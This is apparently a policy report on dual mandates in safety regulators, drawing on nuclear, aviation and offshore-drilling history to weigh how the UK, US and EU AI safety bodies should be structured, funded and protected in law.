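Congress set up the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly for weapons work. In 1954 it told the AEC to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and also to protect the public from that industry's radiation. Walker and Wellock (2010) treat the AEC fairly gently in their account of what followed, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, although they were historians at the agency that took over its safety work and had some reason to prefer that agency.

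In January 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for permission to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had little experience with this type of reactor. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advised that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was under attack in Congress for the slow pace of private nuclear power. To show progress, he told a House committee that the companies would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor.

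The commissioners approved the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, on the condition that the companies settle the safety questions before running the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," and said that waiting might delay an important programme. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress only if it was kept secret. In October 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted after a metal plate came loose and blocked the coolant. The accident does not prove that a separate regulator would have refused the permit.

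Walker and Wellock conclude that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) considered growth more urgent than safety, but never more important. A new reactor was a "tangible" sign of progress, while the doubts about it were "ethereal". The AEC also gave growth priority in other decisions. In the late 1960s it opposed bills that would have let it control the hot water discharged by nuclear plants, unless coal plants faced the same limits, because it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive. In 1971, after small-scale tests of emergency cooling had failed, it rushed out interim rules to prevent licensing delays.

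Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission through the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. Promotion and research went to a body that later became part of the Energy Department, and licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's five members serve five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the president may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Safety was only one motive for the split. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon had asked for a separate agency partly to speed up licensing.

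According to Walker and Wellock, it was harder for developers of nuclear power to override the safety judgement of the new regulator, the NRC. The NRC still did not foresee the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which about half of a reactor core melted. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. After the accident, the NRC stopped granting operating licences, issued no full-power licence until August 1980, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site. An agency that also had to promote the industry would have found it much harder to order that pause.

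### The Federal Aviation Administration

Congress took a lighter approach with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), changing its instructions without breaking it up. FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* explains that the 1958 law required the agency to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both its development and safety, and also to promote civil aviation. In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, later found that one of the causes was the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

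That October, Congress amended the FAA's duties in *104th Congress Public Law 264*, under the heading "Elimination of dual mandate". One of the provision's authors told the Senate that its purpose was to make safety "paramount", according to the Congressional Record. The FAA's list of public-interest considerations now begins with "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce". Congress struck out "promoting" but kept "encouraging", and a neighbouring section is still titled "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". Congress thus ranked safety above promotion but kept both duties. The Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict* points out that the FAA also still has a mandate both to promote and to regulate commercial space flight.

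From February 2009 to January 2025, American passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person. Better aircraft, training and data all contributed, so nobody can isolate the effect of changing a few words.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how little effect those words could have by themselves. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737* (2020). The investigators also criticised "conflicted representation", in which Boeing employees carried out checks on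 the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX* (2020) lists this among five main factors. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

A 1996 law made safety the FAA's first priority, 22 years before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018. Boeing's influence came through its expertise and its access to the agency, which the law had not changed. The crashes are therefore good evidence that a regulator with the right mandate can still depend on the company it regulates. They are weak evidence against giving promotion to a different agency, since Congress never did that with aviation.

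### Japan's nuclear safety agency

Although Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had no official duty to promote nuclear power, it belonged to the economy ministry, which did. Officials rotated between the ministry's promoting and regulating offices, so a NISA inspector's next post might depend on people whose plans the inspector had delayed.

After the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns, Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission described the relationship between NISA, the nuclear regulator, and TEPCO, the plant's owner, as regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was meant to check. Both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off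 all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave no specific order to fix it. The commission concluded that long-standing collusion had created the conditions for a disaster that people "could and should" have avoided, as Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* reported.

Japan's parliament abolished NISA in 2012 and created a Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the environment ministry. Officials who transferred from the economy ministry generally could not go back. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because an active fault might run beneath it, its first refusal under the post-Fukushima standards. Such decisions deprive Japan of a great deal of electricity, and a regulator inside the economy ministry would have felt that loss more directly.

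NISA is relevant to anyone designing an AI body because its parent had a mandate to promote the industry NISA regulated, even though NISA's own duties appeared free of conflict. The UK institute is close to a similar conflict because the Cabinet Office houses both it and the government's AI strategy.

### The Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, collect the government's share of the revenue and police safety. MMS took some royalties in oil, which it then sold. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous spill. A presidential commission found that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" "from birth", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Former senator Bob Graham, who co-chaired the commission, said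 the department had consistently put revenue ahead of safety (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

The agency's funding also stayed flat for two decades while deepwater drilling grew dramatically, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. Tight funding alone might therefore explain some of the weak inspection, although a department that earns its revenue from drilling has little reason to pay for more inspectors.

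By 2011 the Interior Department had divided the work among separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue. While the split was still under way, Graham and his co-chairman said it did not go far enough because every division still reported to the same undersecretary.

On 10 July 2026 the Interior secretary, Doug Burgum, signed an order reuniting offshore leasing and safety in a Marine Minerals Administration, leaving only revenue separate. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* makes a serious case that the leasing and safety bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, shared regional cities, and oversaw nearly 1,300 offshore structures with more than 12,000 inspections a year. Every safety regulation adopted since 2010 stays in force. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces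 an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said the merger came from a long-discussed wish for efficiency, not from oil industry pressure.

The order is weaker on history. The department wrote that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed the companies, not the organisation of MMS. The commission blamed the companies' mistakes, as Rusch sets out in *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, but it also blamed the conflict of interest inside MMS. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists objected to the merger because it reversed a central reform. Nobody can yet say whether safety will suffer, but the episode shows that when one secretary splits an agency by order, a later secretary can undo the split the same way.

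### How a split wears away

The NRC had much stronger protection because Congress had written its independence into law. It has moved closer to the promoters since 2024, even though that law has not been repealed.

Congress's 2024 ADVANCE Act led the NRC to adopt a new mission statement. By July 2025 its commissioners were describing their mission as "to enable the safe and secure use of nuclear technologies" (American Nuclear Society's *NRC confronts "unprecedented position"* (2025)). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, focusing on "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy", and to decide licence applications by fixed deadlines (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025)).

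In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He said he was removed "without cause". A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

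The White House also began to review the NRC's significant draft rules, and the president settles any disagreement between the two. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reported that Energy Department officials sat on a board steering the NRC's reform and that more than a tenth of the agency's staff had left in a year. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC took major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. Closer control did not always speed up rulemaking. For example, the commissioners were ready in May 2025 to publish a draft rule for fusion reactors that the industry wanted, but it was still in White House review the following February.

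Some lawyers see less change. Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026 Poised* (2026) describes the new mission statement as keeping the agency "non-promotional" while making it quicker, and notes that Hanson did not challenge his removal. The NRC (2026) says it was restructured for speed "without sacrificing safety". All five commissioners told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that independence was critical to the future of American nuclear energy, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* (2026). Still, the president has taken over part of the weighing that the 1974 act gave to the commission, and the act's text does not show this, although quicker licensing may prove harmless.

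### The case for one body

The oldest argument for combining the two jobs is that qualified people are scarce. After the Detroit permit, a congressional staff study advised against splitting the AEC, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead established the expert panel in law, made its reports on licensing cases public and required hearings on every reactor application. AI has the same shortage. If a country has 20 people able to test a frontier model, dividing them between two bodies might leave both weak.

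The shortage of specialists is a good reason to combine the two roles during a start-up period, but it becomes a weaker one as the field grows. It is also a weaker reason than it seems, because the staff who promote AI seldom need the testers' rare skills every day and can borrow a specialist for a month without giving that specialist a growth target.

Supporters of combining the two roles also argue that safety helps a technology gain adoption. Nuclear officials in the 1950s knew that one bad accident could set their industry back many years, and the British government makes a milder version of this argument about AI. In October 1971 the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told a gathering of industrial groups that nuclear power needed a safe, reliable product and public confidence in it, but warned them not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial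 battles". He was right to separate the two, because buyers gain confidence from a tester who has nothing to sell. The more adoption depends on trust, the less the tester should promote the technology.

The hardest argument to answer for giving one body both roles is that promotional work helps it survive. A body whose only work is to find problems has few powerful friends. The NRC survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). But in 2025 the president ordered its reform on the grounds that it had failed to approve reactors in recent decades. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, replied that cheap gas and a lack of finance had held the industry back. The US centre now has promotional tasks and still tests models, and a director could reasonably decide to accept a smaller promotional role to help a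 safety body survive.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and the US Minerals Management Service all had dual mandates and served the industries they were meant to police. Politicians abolished all three. A dual mandate may avoid conflict until the first serious failure, after which people treat the body as part of the problem. These cases are a biased sample, though, because inquiries study agencies that failed and tend to overlook those that did well. We can learn from them how a dual mandate can go wrong, but little about how often it does.

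### What applies to a body that only tests and advises

Several of these lessons apply to agencies whose approval companies need, but not to bodies that don't approve models. The conditional permit in Michigan, licensing deadlines and Boeing's role in approving its own aircraft all arise from that need for approval. The lessons matter to the EU AI Office, which both promotes and restrains AI, and to the separate regulator that the Commons committee proposes for Britain.

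A testing body with no power to stop a launch can still choose a less sensitive subject to test, delay a report until after the launch, or list the one fixed flaw above the four open ones. The closest precedent is the AEC's expert panel of 1956, which had the same limit. The AEC was entitled to overrule the panel's advice but was wrong to keep it from Congress and the governor of Michigan. The 1957 publication rule fixed this without splitting the AEC. A firm right to publish probably does more good for a testing body than separating it from a promotional unit.

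Promoting AI may nevertheless harm a tester more than a regulator, because a regulator that nobody trusts can still refuse a licence, while a tester relies entirely on its credibility. In the early 1970s most radiation experts agreed with the AEC that two of its critics had greatly exaggerated the cancer risk from nuclear plants, yet many people did not believe the AEC. One student who had heard an expert defend the AEC's position said, "Dr. Bond sounds good, but we can't believe him. He works for the government."

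Careers, targets and parent ministries affect both kinds of body. A government that can afford two units should therefore give the promotion of AI to one and testing to the other, and set their heads different targets. The testing body can keep research that happens to increase adoption, as long as it has no adoption target. A government that can afford only one unit should state in writing that safety comes first and let the testers publish findings that the head dislikes. If the body later gains power to approve or block releases, these safeguards are no longer enough, and the legislature should move promotion to another body.

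### A checklist for reading a mandate

The wording of a mandate gives the first clues. Some of the phrases below are harmless on their own, but each is a reason to ask the question beside it.

| Phrase | Where it occurs | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Promote", "encourage", "development" | The AEC's duties from 1954; the FAA's before and after 1996 | Which duty wins when they conflict? |
| "Highest priorities" | The FAA's duties since 1996 | What are the lower priorities, and who pursues them? |
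| "Balancing safety concerns with the benefits" | The White House order to the NRC | Why is the safety body doing the balancing, and can anyone see how? |
| "Enable the safe and secure use" | The NRC's commissioners in 2025 | Does the body count approvals, or problems found? |
| "Responsible development" with an "integrated focus on safety" | The Department of the Interior on its merged offshore agency | Can the safety staff stop a development? |
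| "Dominance", "leadership" | The offshore merger order; the US centre's tasks | Would a bad result about a national company count as a failure? |
| "Burdensome", "red tape" | The US centre's tasks; the NRC in 2026 | Has anyone decided in advance that the rules are the problem? |
| "Increased adoption" | The UK institute's founding paper | Is adoption a hoped-for result or a target? |

A mandate with none of these phrases can still hide a second job, as NISA's did. The remaining checks are about how the body works:

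- Find out whether the official one level up answers for the industry's growth, and who writes the head's annual review.
- Look at where senior staff go next. If the good jobs are all on the promoting side, the inspectors know it.
- Check whether a minister can merge the body with its promotional neighbour by signing an order.
- Ask for the last warning that the leadership rejected. If nobody outside can read it, the Michigan problem has returned.
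- Watch for a head who agrees to appear at a developer's launch before the tests are finished, as Strauss did with the ground-breaking.

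## Choosing the body's legal form, reporting line and funding

A testing body with a sound mandate can still lose its director, its money or its permission to publish within days if ministers alone control them. Legal forms differ in who appoints and dismisses the head, who sets the budget, who can stop a publication, and what law a government would have to change to override the body. The table shows these differences for the forms that governments have chosen for AI bodies. The last two rows cover British advisers on other subjects, whose independence Parliament wrote into law.

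| Body | Who appoints and dismisses the head | Who sets the budget | Who can stop a publication | Protection in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute (unit in a ministry) | The Cabinet Office | The Cabinet Office, from its Treasury allocation | Ministers | None of its own |
| US centre (unit in a science agency) | The Commerce Department, though the White House forced out one head in 2026 | Congress, within NIST's yearly funding | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House | None of its own; a bill is before Congress |
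| EU AI Office (regulator inside the executive) | The European Commission | The Commission, within the EU budget | The Commission | The AI Act fixes the powers; a Commission decision created the office |
| Bodies in Singapore, Canada and India (universities and research hubs) | The host institution or the sponsoring ministry | The sponsoring ministry, by grant | The ministry for official guidance; usually nobody for academic papers | Academic freedom and the terms of the grant |
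| Climate Change Committee | Ministers of the UK's four governments, who may dismiss only on listed grounds | The same governments, by grant | Nobody | Climate Change Act 2008 |
| Office for Budget Responsibility | The Chancellor, who needs a Commons committee's consent to appoint or dismiss | The Treasury | Nobody | Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 |

### A regulator inside the executive, and hubs in universities

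The EU AI Office has strong powers but little independence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which became law that summer, lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and order changes. From August 2026 the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office does this work on the Commission's behalf, while its other units support AI research and European start-ups. A future Commission could reorganise the office without a new law, but it would still have to carry out its duties under the act.

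A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, so the office has good reason to collect sound evidence. Outsiders would find it much harder to challenge a decision not to act against a model. The AI Act partly addresses this with a scientific panel of independent experts, who may send the office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission selects the experts and need not act on an alert, but the alert leaves a record that it was warned.

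Singapore, Canada and India rely more on universities. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre is at Nanyang Technological University, and state agencies started it with S$50 million. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The industry ministry houses it, and much of the research goes through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics. India announced a "hub and spoke" institute in January 2025. The government chooses the themes, and universities and research institutes carry out the projects.

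A professor can publish a paper that embarrasses the government without a minister's approval, but the ministry can still exert pressure by declining to fund the next project. Universities also struggle to protect state secrets and unreleased models, which limits pre-release testing. When the evidence is spread across twelve research groups, nobody is responsible for telling the government what it means as a whole. A university-based body suits a country that mainly wants research and trained people.

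### The US centre from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration set up the centre at NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Companies were used to working with NIST on standards and had no reason to fear a fine from it. But no act of Congress created the institute or listed its duties, so the next administration could change both without a vote.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, with spreading AI through the American economy first and the secure deployment of American AI fourth.

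The centre then lost two directors in three months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

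The centre's public work shrank over the same months. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit models voluntarily before release. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The centre kept testing models internally.

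The Associated Press overstated the case in November when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST, 2026). It reported findings on another Chinese model, jointly with the UK institute, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A draft guide to measuring uplift is open for public comment until February 2027, according to NIST's news page.

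However, both assessments concern Chinese models, and harsh findings about those suit American policy. Even these reports became narrower. In August Representative Ro Khanna complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

The centre's third name followed Trump's September order on terminology, whose stated purpose was to reflect AI's "limitless opportunities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The reporting line changed next. On 12 October CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser.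 Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November two former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

### Whether closeness to the White House helps

Critics of the new reporting line fear that officials will alter findings or play them down to please the technology industry. Nobody has yet produced an altered finding, but there is evidence of missing reports, which are harder to detect than false ones because readers do not know what they would have contained. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, has a related worry about secrecy. In the longer version of the Associated Press story carried by América TeVé, he argues that the administration is treating model safety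 as a national security matter, which pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background.

Supporters reply that the centre had little influence where it was and could gain prominence and money by moving closer to the president. They have a good case on influence. In 2026 the government took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline, and the centre seems to have tested the model concerned days earlier. Transformer reports that the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. A White House official justified the move by pointing to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

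Their argument about funding is weaker, because Congress sets the centre's budget. In July, months before the reported move, Kratsios told a House committee that the centre would benefit from more resources. Influence that depends on access to particular officials can also end when those officials leave. By 20 November the Pentagon's chief information officer had replaced Cairncross, according to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

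The move also makes it harder for Congress to learn what the testers found. The Commerce Department was already slow to respond. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that it had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). The White House is usually even harder to question, because presidents often claim a right to keep their advisers' advice confidential.

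### What the money buys

The centre received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Developers released far more capable models over that time, so flat funding meant less testing per model. The UK institute's £66 million is about eight times as much. Transformer calculates the ratio as almost six because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan to the American figure.

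Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. This suggests that money and staff matter, but the centre may have reported weaknesses that the companies did not credit to it or could not disclose.

Congress is considering a bill, H.R. 9363, that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He withdrew an amendment to authorise that amount, and a House rule prevented the bill from going above $20 million. Authorisation only permits spending, and a separate appropriations act has to provide the money,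 so a safety body can be established in law and still lack the funds to do its work.

The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed the Energy, State and War departments as alternatives, because the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, exists to promote growth. But a new parent department would have its own interests. The War Department, for example, is a large buyer of AI and would be judging products it wants to use.

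### The British institute at the centre of government

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also promised to make the institute an arm's-length body, but two years later it is still a unit within a ministry.

Ministers have changed the UK's AI Safety Institute twice without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute during a speech in Munich. He told the audience that its scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" and did not decide what counts as bias or discrimination (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). A narrow remit may protect testers from political rows they cannot win. But if a minister can remove bias from the remit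 in a speech, a minister can also remove biological weapons that way.

The other change was that Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, so documents that name the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as its parent are out of date. Narayan, the AI minister, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned at the time that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Such departures would seriously harm a body whose main asset is a small group of specialists whom developers would gladly hire.

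The institute's leaders have also held posts close to the prime minister. In August 2025 Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser and divided her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). In September 2026 she stepped back from both for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce leads the government's AI strategy and, in the Cabinet Office's words, is meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. Narayan thanked Leung and credited her with building the institute and setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centres.

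This overlap gives the institute an audience that the US centre lacked. The institute's leaders wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the next day he quoted the letter before a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

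According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute published the letter because Burnham asked it to. The letter supported his call for an international agreement. A letter calling his policy inadequate would have needed the same permission, and nobody outside government can know whether one exists. Even if a sympathetic prime minister lets a British institute publish freely, it has almost no legal protection, like the US centre.

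### Two advisers with a statute

The Climate Change Committee is a panel of experts with its own staff. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires it to advise ministers on each "carbon budget", a legal cap on UK emissions over five years, and to publish its advice. Ministers may choose a different cap, but then they must publish their reasons. Each year the committee also reports to Parliament on the progress made and the progress still needed, and the government must reply. Ministers may direct the committee's work, but not the content of its advice.

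Parliament has therefore told this body to recommend rules, the fourth of the five positions, so its chair can propose a number for ministers to put into law without exceeding the role. In the case of Model X, a similar act would require an AI committee to advise on how much uplift a released model may give novices. Ministers would set the limit. If they chose 30 points when the committee had advised 20, they would have to explain the difference to Parliament.

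The Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official forecasts of Britain's economy and public finances. The 2011 act gives it "complete discretion" over how it does its work and a right to information from government departments, but it must base its forecasts on current government policy and "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". It can therefore report that the Chancellor is on course to miss a target, but not compare the Chancellor's plan with the opposition's.

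That law limits the office to the second position, publishing findings. An AI body under the same restriction could report that Model X breaches the ministers' limit while screening is voluntary, but it could not estimate how many novices would have succeeded under compulsory screening. The restriction helps to keep the forecasters out of party politics, but it also stops them from publishing the comparison that a legislator would find most useful.

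In September 2022 the UK government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without asking the Office for Budget Responsibility for a forecast, although the office had offered one. Markets reacted badly, and the government reversed most of the cuts. The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 now lets the office publish an assessment on its own initiative if a government announces very large fiscal measures without a forecast. An AI safety body needs the same right, since a minister who expects bad news may not ask for advice.

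The Climate Change Committee's weak point was its appointments. Its chair, Lord Deben, left in 2023, soon after the committee reported a sharp fall in its confidence in the government's plans. The governments then left an interim chair in place for about two years. The law restricted dismissal but set no deadline for filling a vacancy. A determined majority in Parliament can also repeal the law itself, and in October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if it returned to power. Repeal would at least require a public vote in Parliament.

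### Who should hold the power to enforce

Under the Commons committee's *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), a separate regulator would draw on the institute's evidence, and ministers would decide what risks society should accept because they answer to Parliament. SCL summarises the underlying principle as being that companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what evidence, how to challenge them, and who acts on a breach.

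This division answers the objection that testers have no authority to choose how much danger is tolerable. It also lets the institute keep working with developers, because its staff would not issue penalties. But the institute would be the weakest of the three. If the bill put only the regulator on a statutory footing, ministers could still edit or delay the evidence on which both the limits and the enforcement depended. A bill that follows the committee should therefore protect the institute's evidence as carefully as the regulator's enforcement.

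Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights prefers one independent statutory body that would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements, take complaints from the public and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Someone harmed by an automated decision would have one place to complain, and a company could not exploit differences between two regulators. But the committee's concerns range from profiling to manipulation and cover the whole supply chain, so a body with that remit might have little time for a handful of frontier models.

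Some people would go further and make the institute the regulator. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that it is well placed for the role because it already has the expertise. That would avoid recruiting a second team from the same small pool. It would also change every conversation between the institute's engineers and a developer's, because an admission could later support a fine. A middle course is to have a separate regulator commission tests from the institute, under a published contract that says what information they share.

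In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokers regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the country. The White House was reviewing a similar plan.

Industry funding could solve the shortage of money but create a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this arrangement with credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the firms whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The article proposes that only neutral money pay for defining what "safe" means, while companies could fund shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body holding unreleased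 models from every company would be a prime target for spies.

Industry money is less dangerous when a law sets the fee and the company cannot withhold it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, raises its budget from compulsory fees on the firms it regulates. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could punish the body by withdrawing its money as well as by refusing access.

### Measuring formal independence

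Formal independence means independence written into law, for example by giving the body's head a fixed term. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built the best-known measure of it in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002), adapting earlier work on central banks. He asked 21 questions about each regulator, covering five areas: the head's status, the board's status, relations with government and parliament, control of money and staff, and regulatory powers.

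Each answer scores between 0 and 1. For example, a regulator scores 1 if nobody can dismiss its head, 0.67 if dismissal requires a reason unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law has no provision on dismissal, and 0 if the appointer can dismiss the head at will. Gilardi averages the scores in each group, then averages the groups.

The table applies the index to three bodies but leaves out the group of questions about boards, because the two AI units have no legally constituted board and the Climate Change Committee's members serve on much the same terms as its chair. It also leaves out a question about overturning binding decisions, because none of the three bodies makes any. The AI units score 0 for accountability to the legislature, on the view that their parent departments answer for them in full.

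| Group of questions | UK institute | US centre | Climate Change Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the head | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Relations with government and legislature | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Money, organisation and staff | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Regulatory powers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

Someone else could reasonably score a few answers differently, but even if the UK institute earned half a point for organising its own teams, its average would still be below 0.05. The committee's 0.78 comes mainly from the ban on ministers directing its advice and from reporting duties that do not require anyone's approval. It scores lower on the status of its head, because ministers choose the chair, set the length of the term and can renew it.

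The two AI units have identical scores, so differences in law cannot explain why, in 2026, one published an unflattering assessment of a leading American model while the White House told the other to stop issuing assessments. The remaining explanations are politics, money and the attitudes of the people in charge.

The index is also a poor guide to designing a body that only advises. It has no question about the body's right to publish or the government's duty to reply, and it awards the top score for funding from outside government, including fees from the regulated industry. Gilardi wanted to measure independence from politicians, so a FINRA-style body that depended on developers could score well. A designer needs a separate check on independence from industry.

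### Whether legal protection changes behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much legal independence affects a regulator's independence in practice. Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) compared 16 regulators in Western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age and its membership of European networks of regulators also mattered. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop's *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) found that regulators with stronger legal protection did tend to be more independent in practice.

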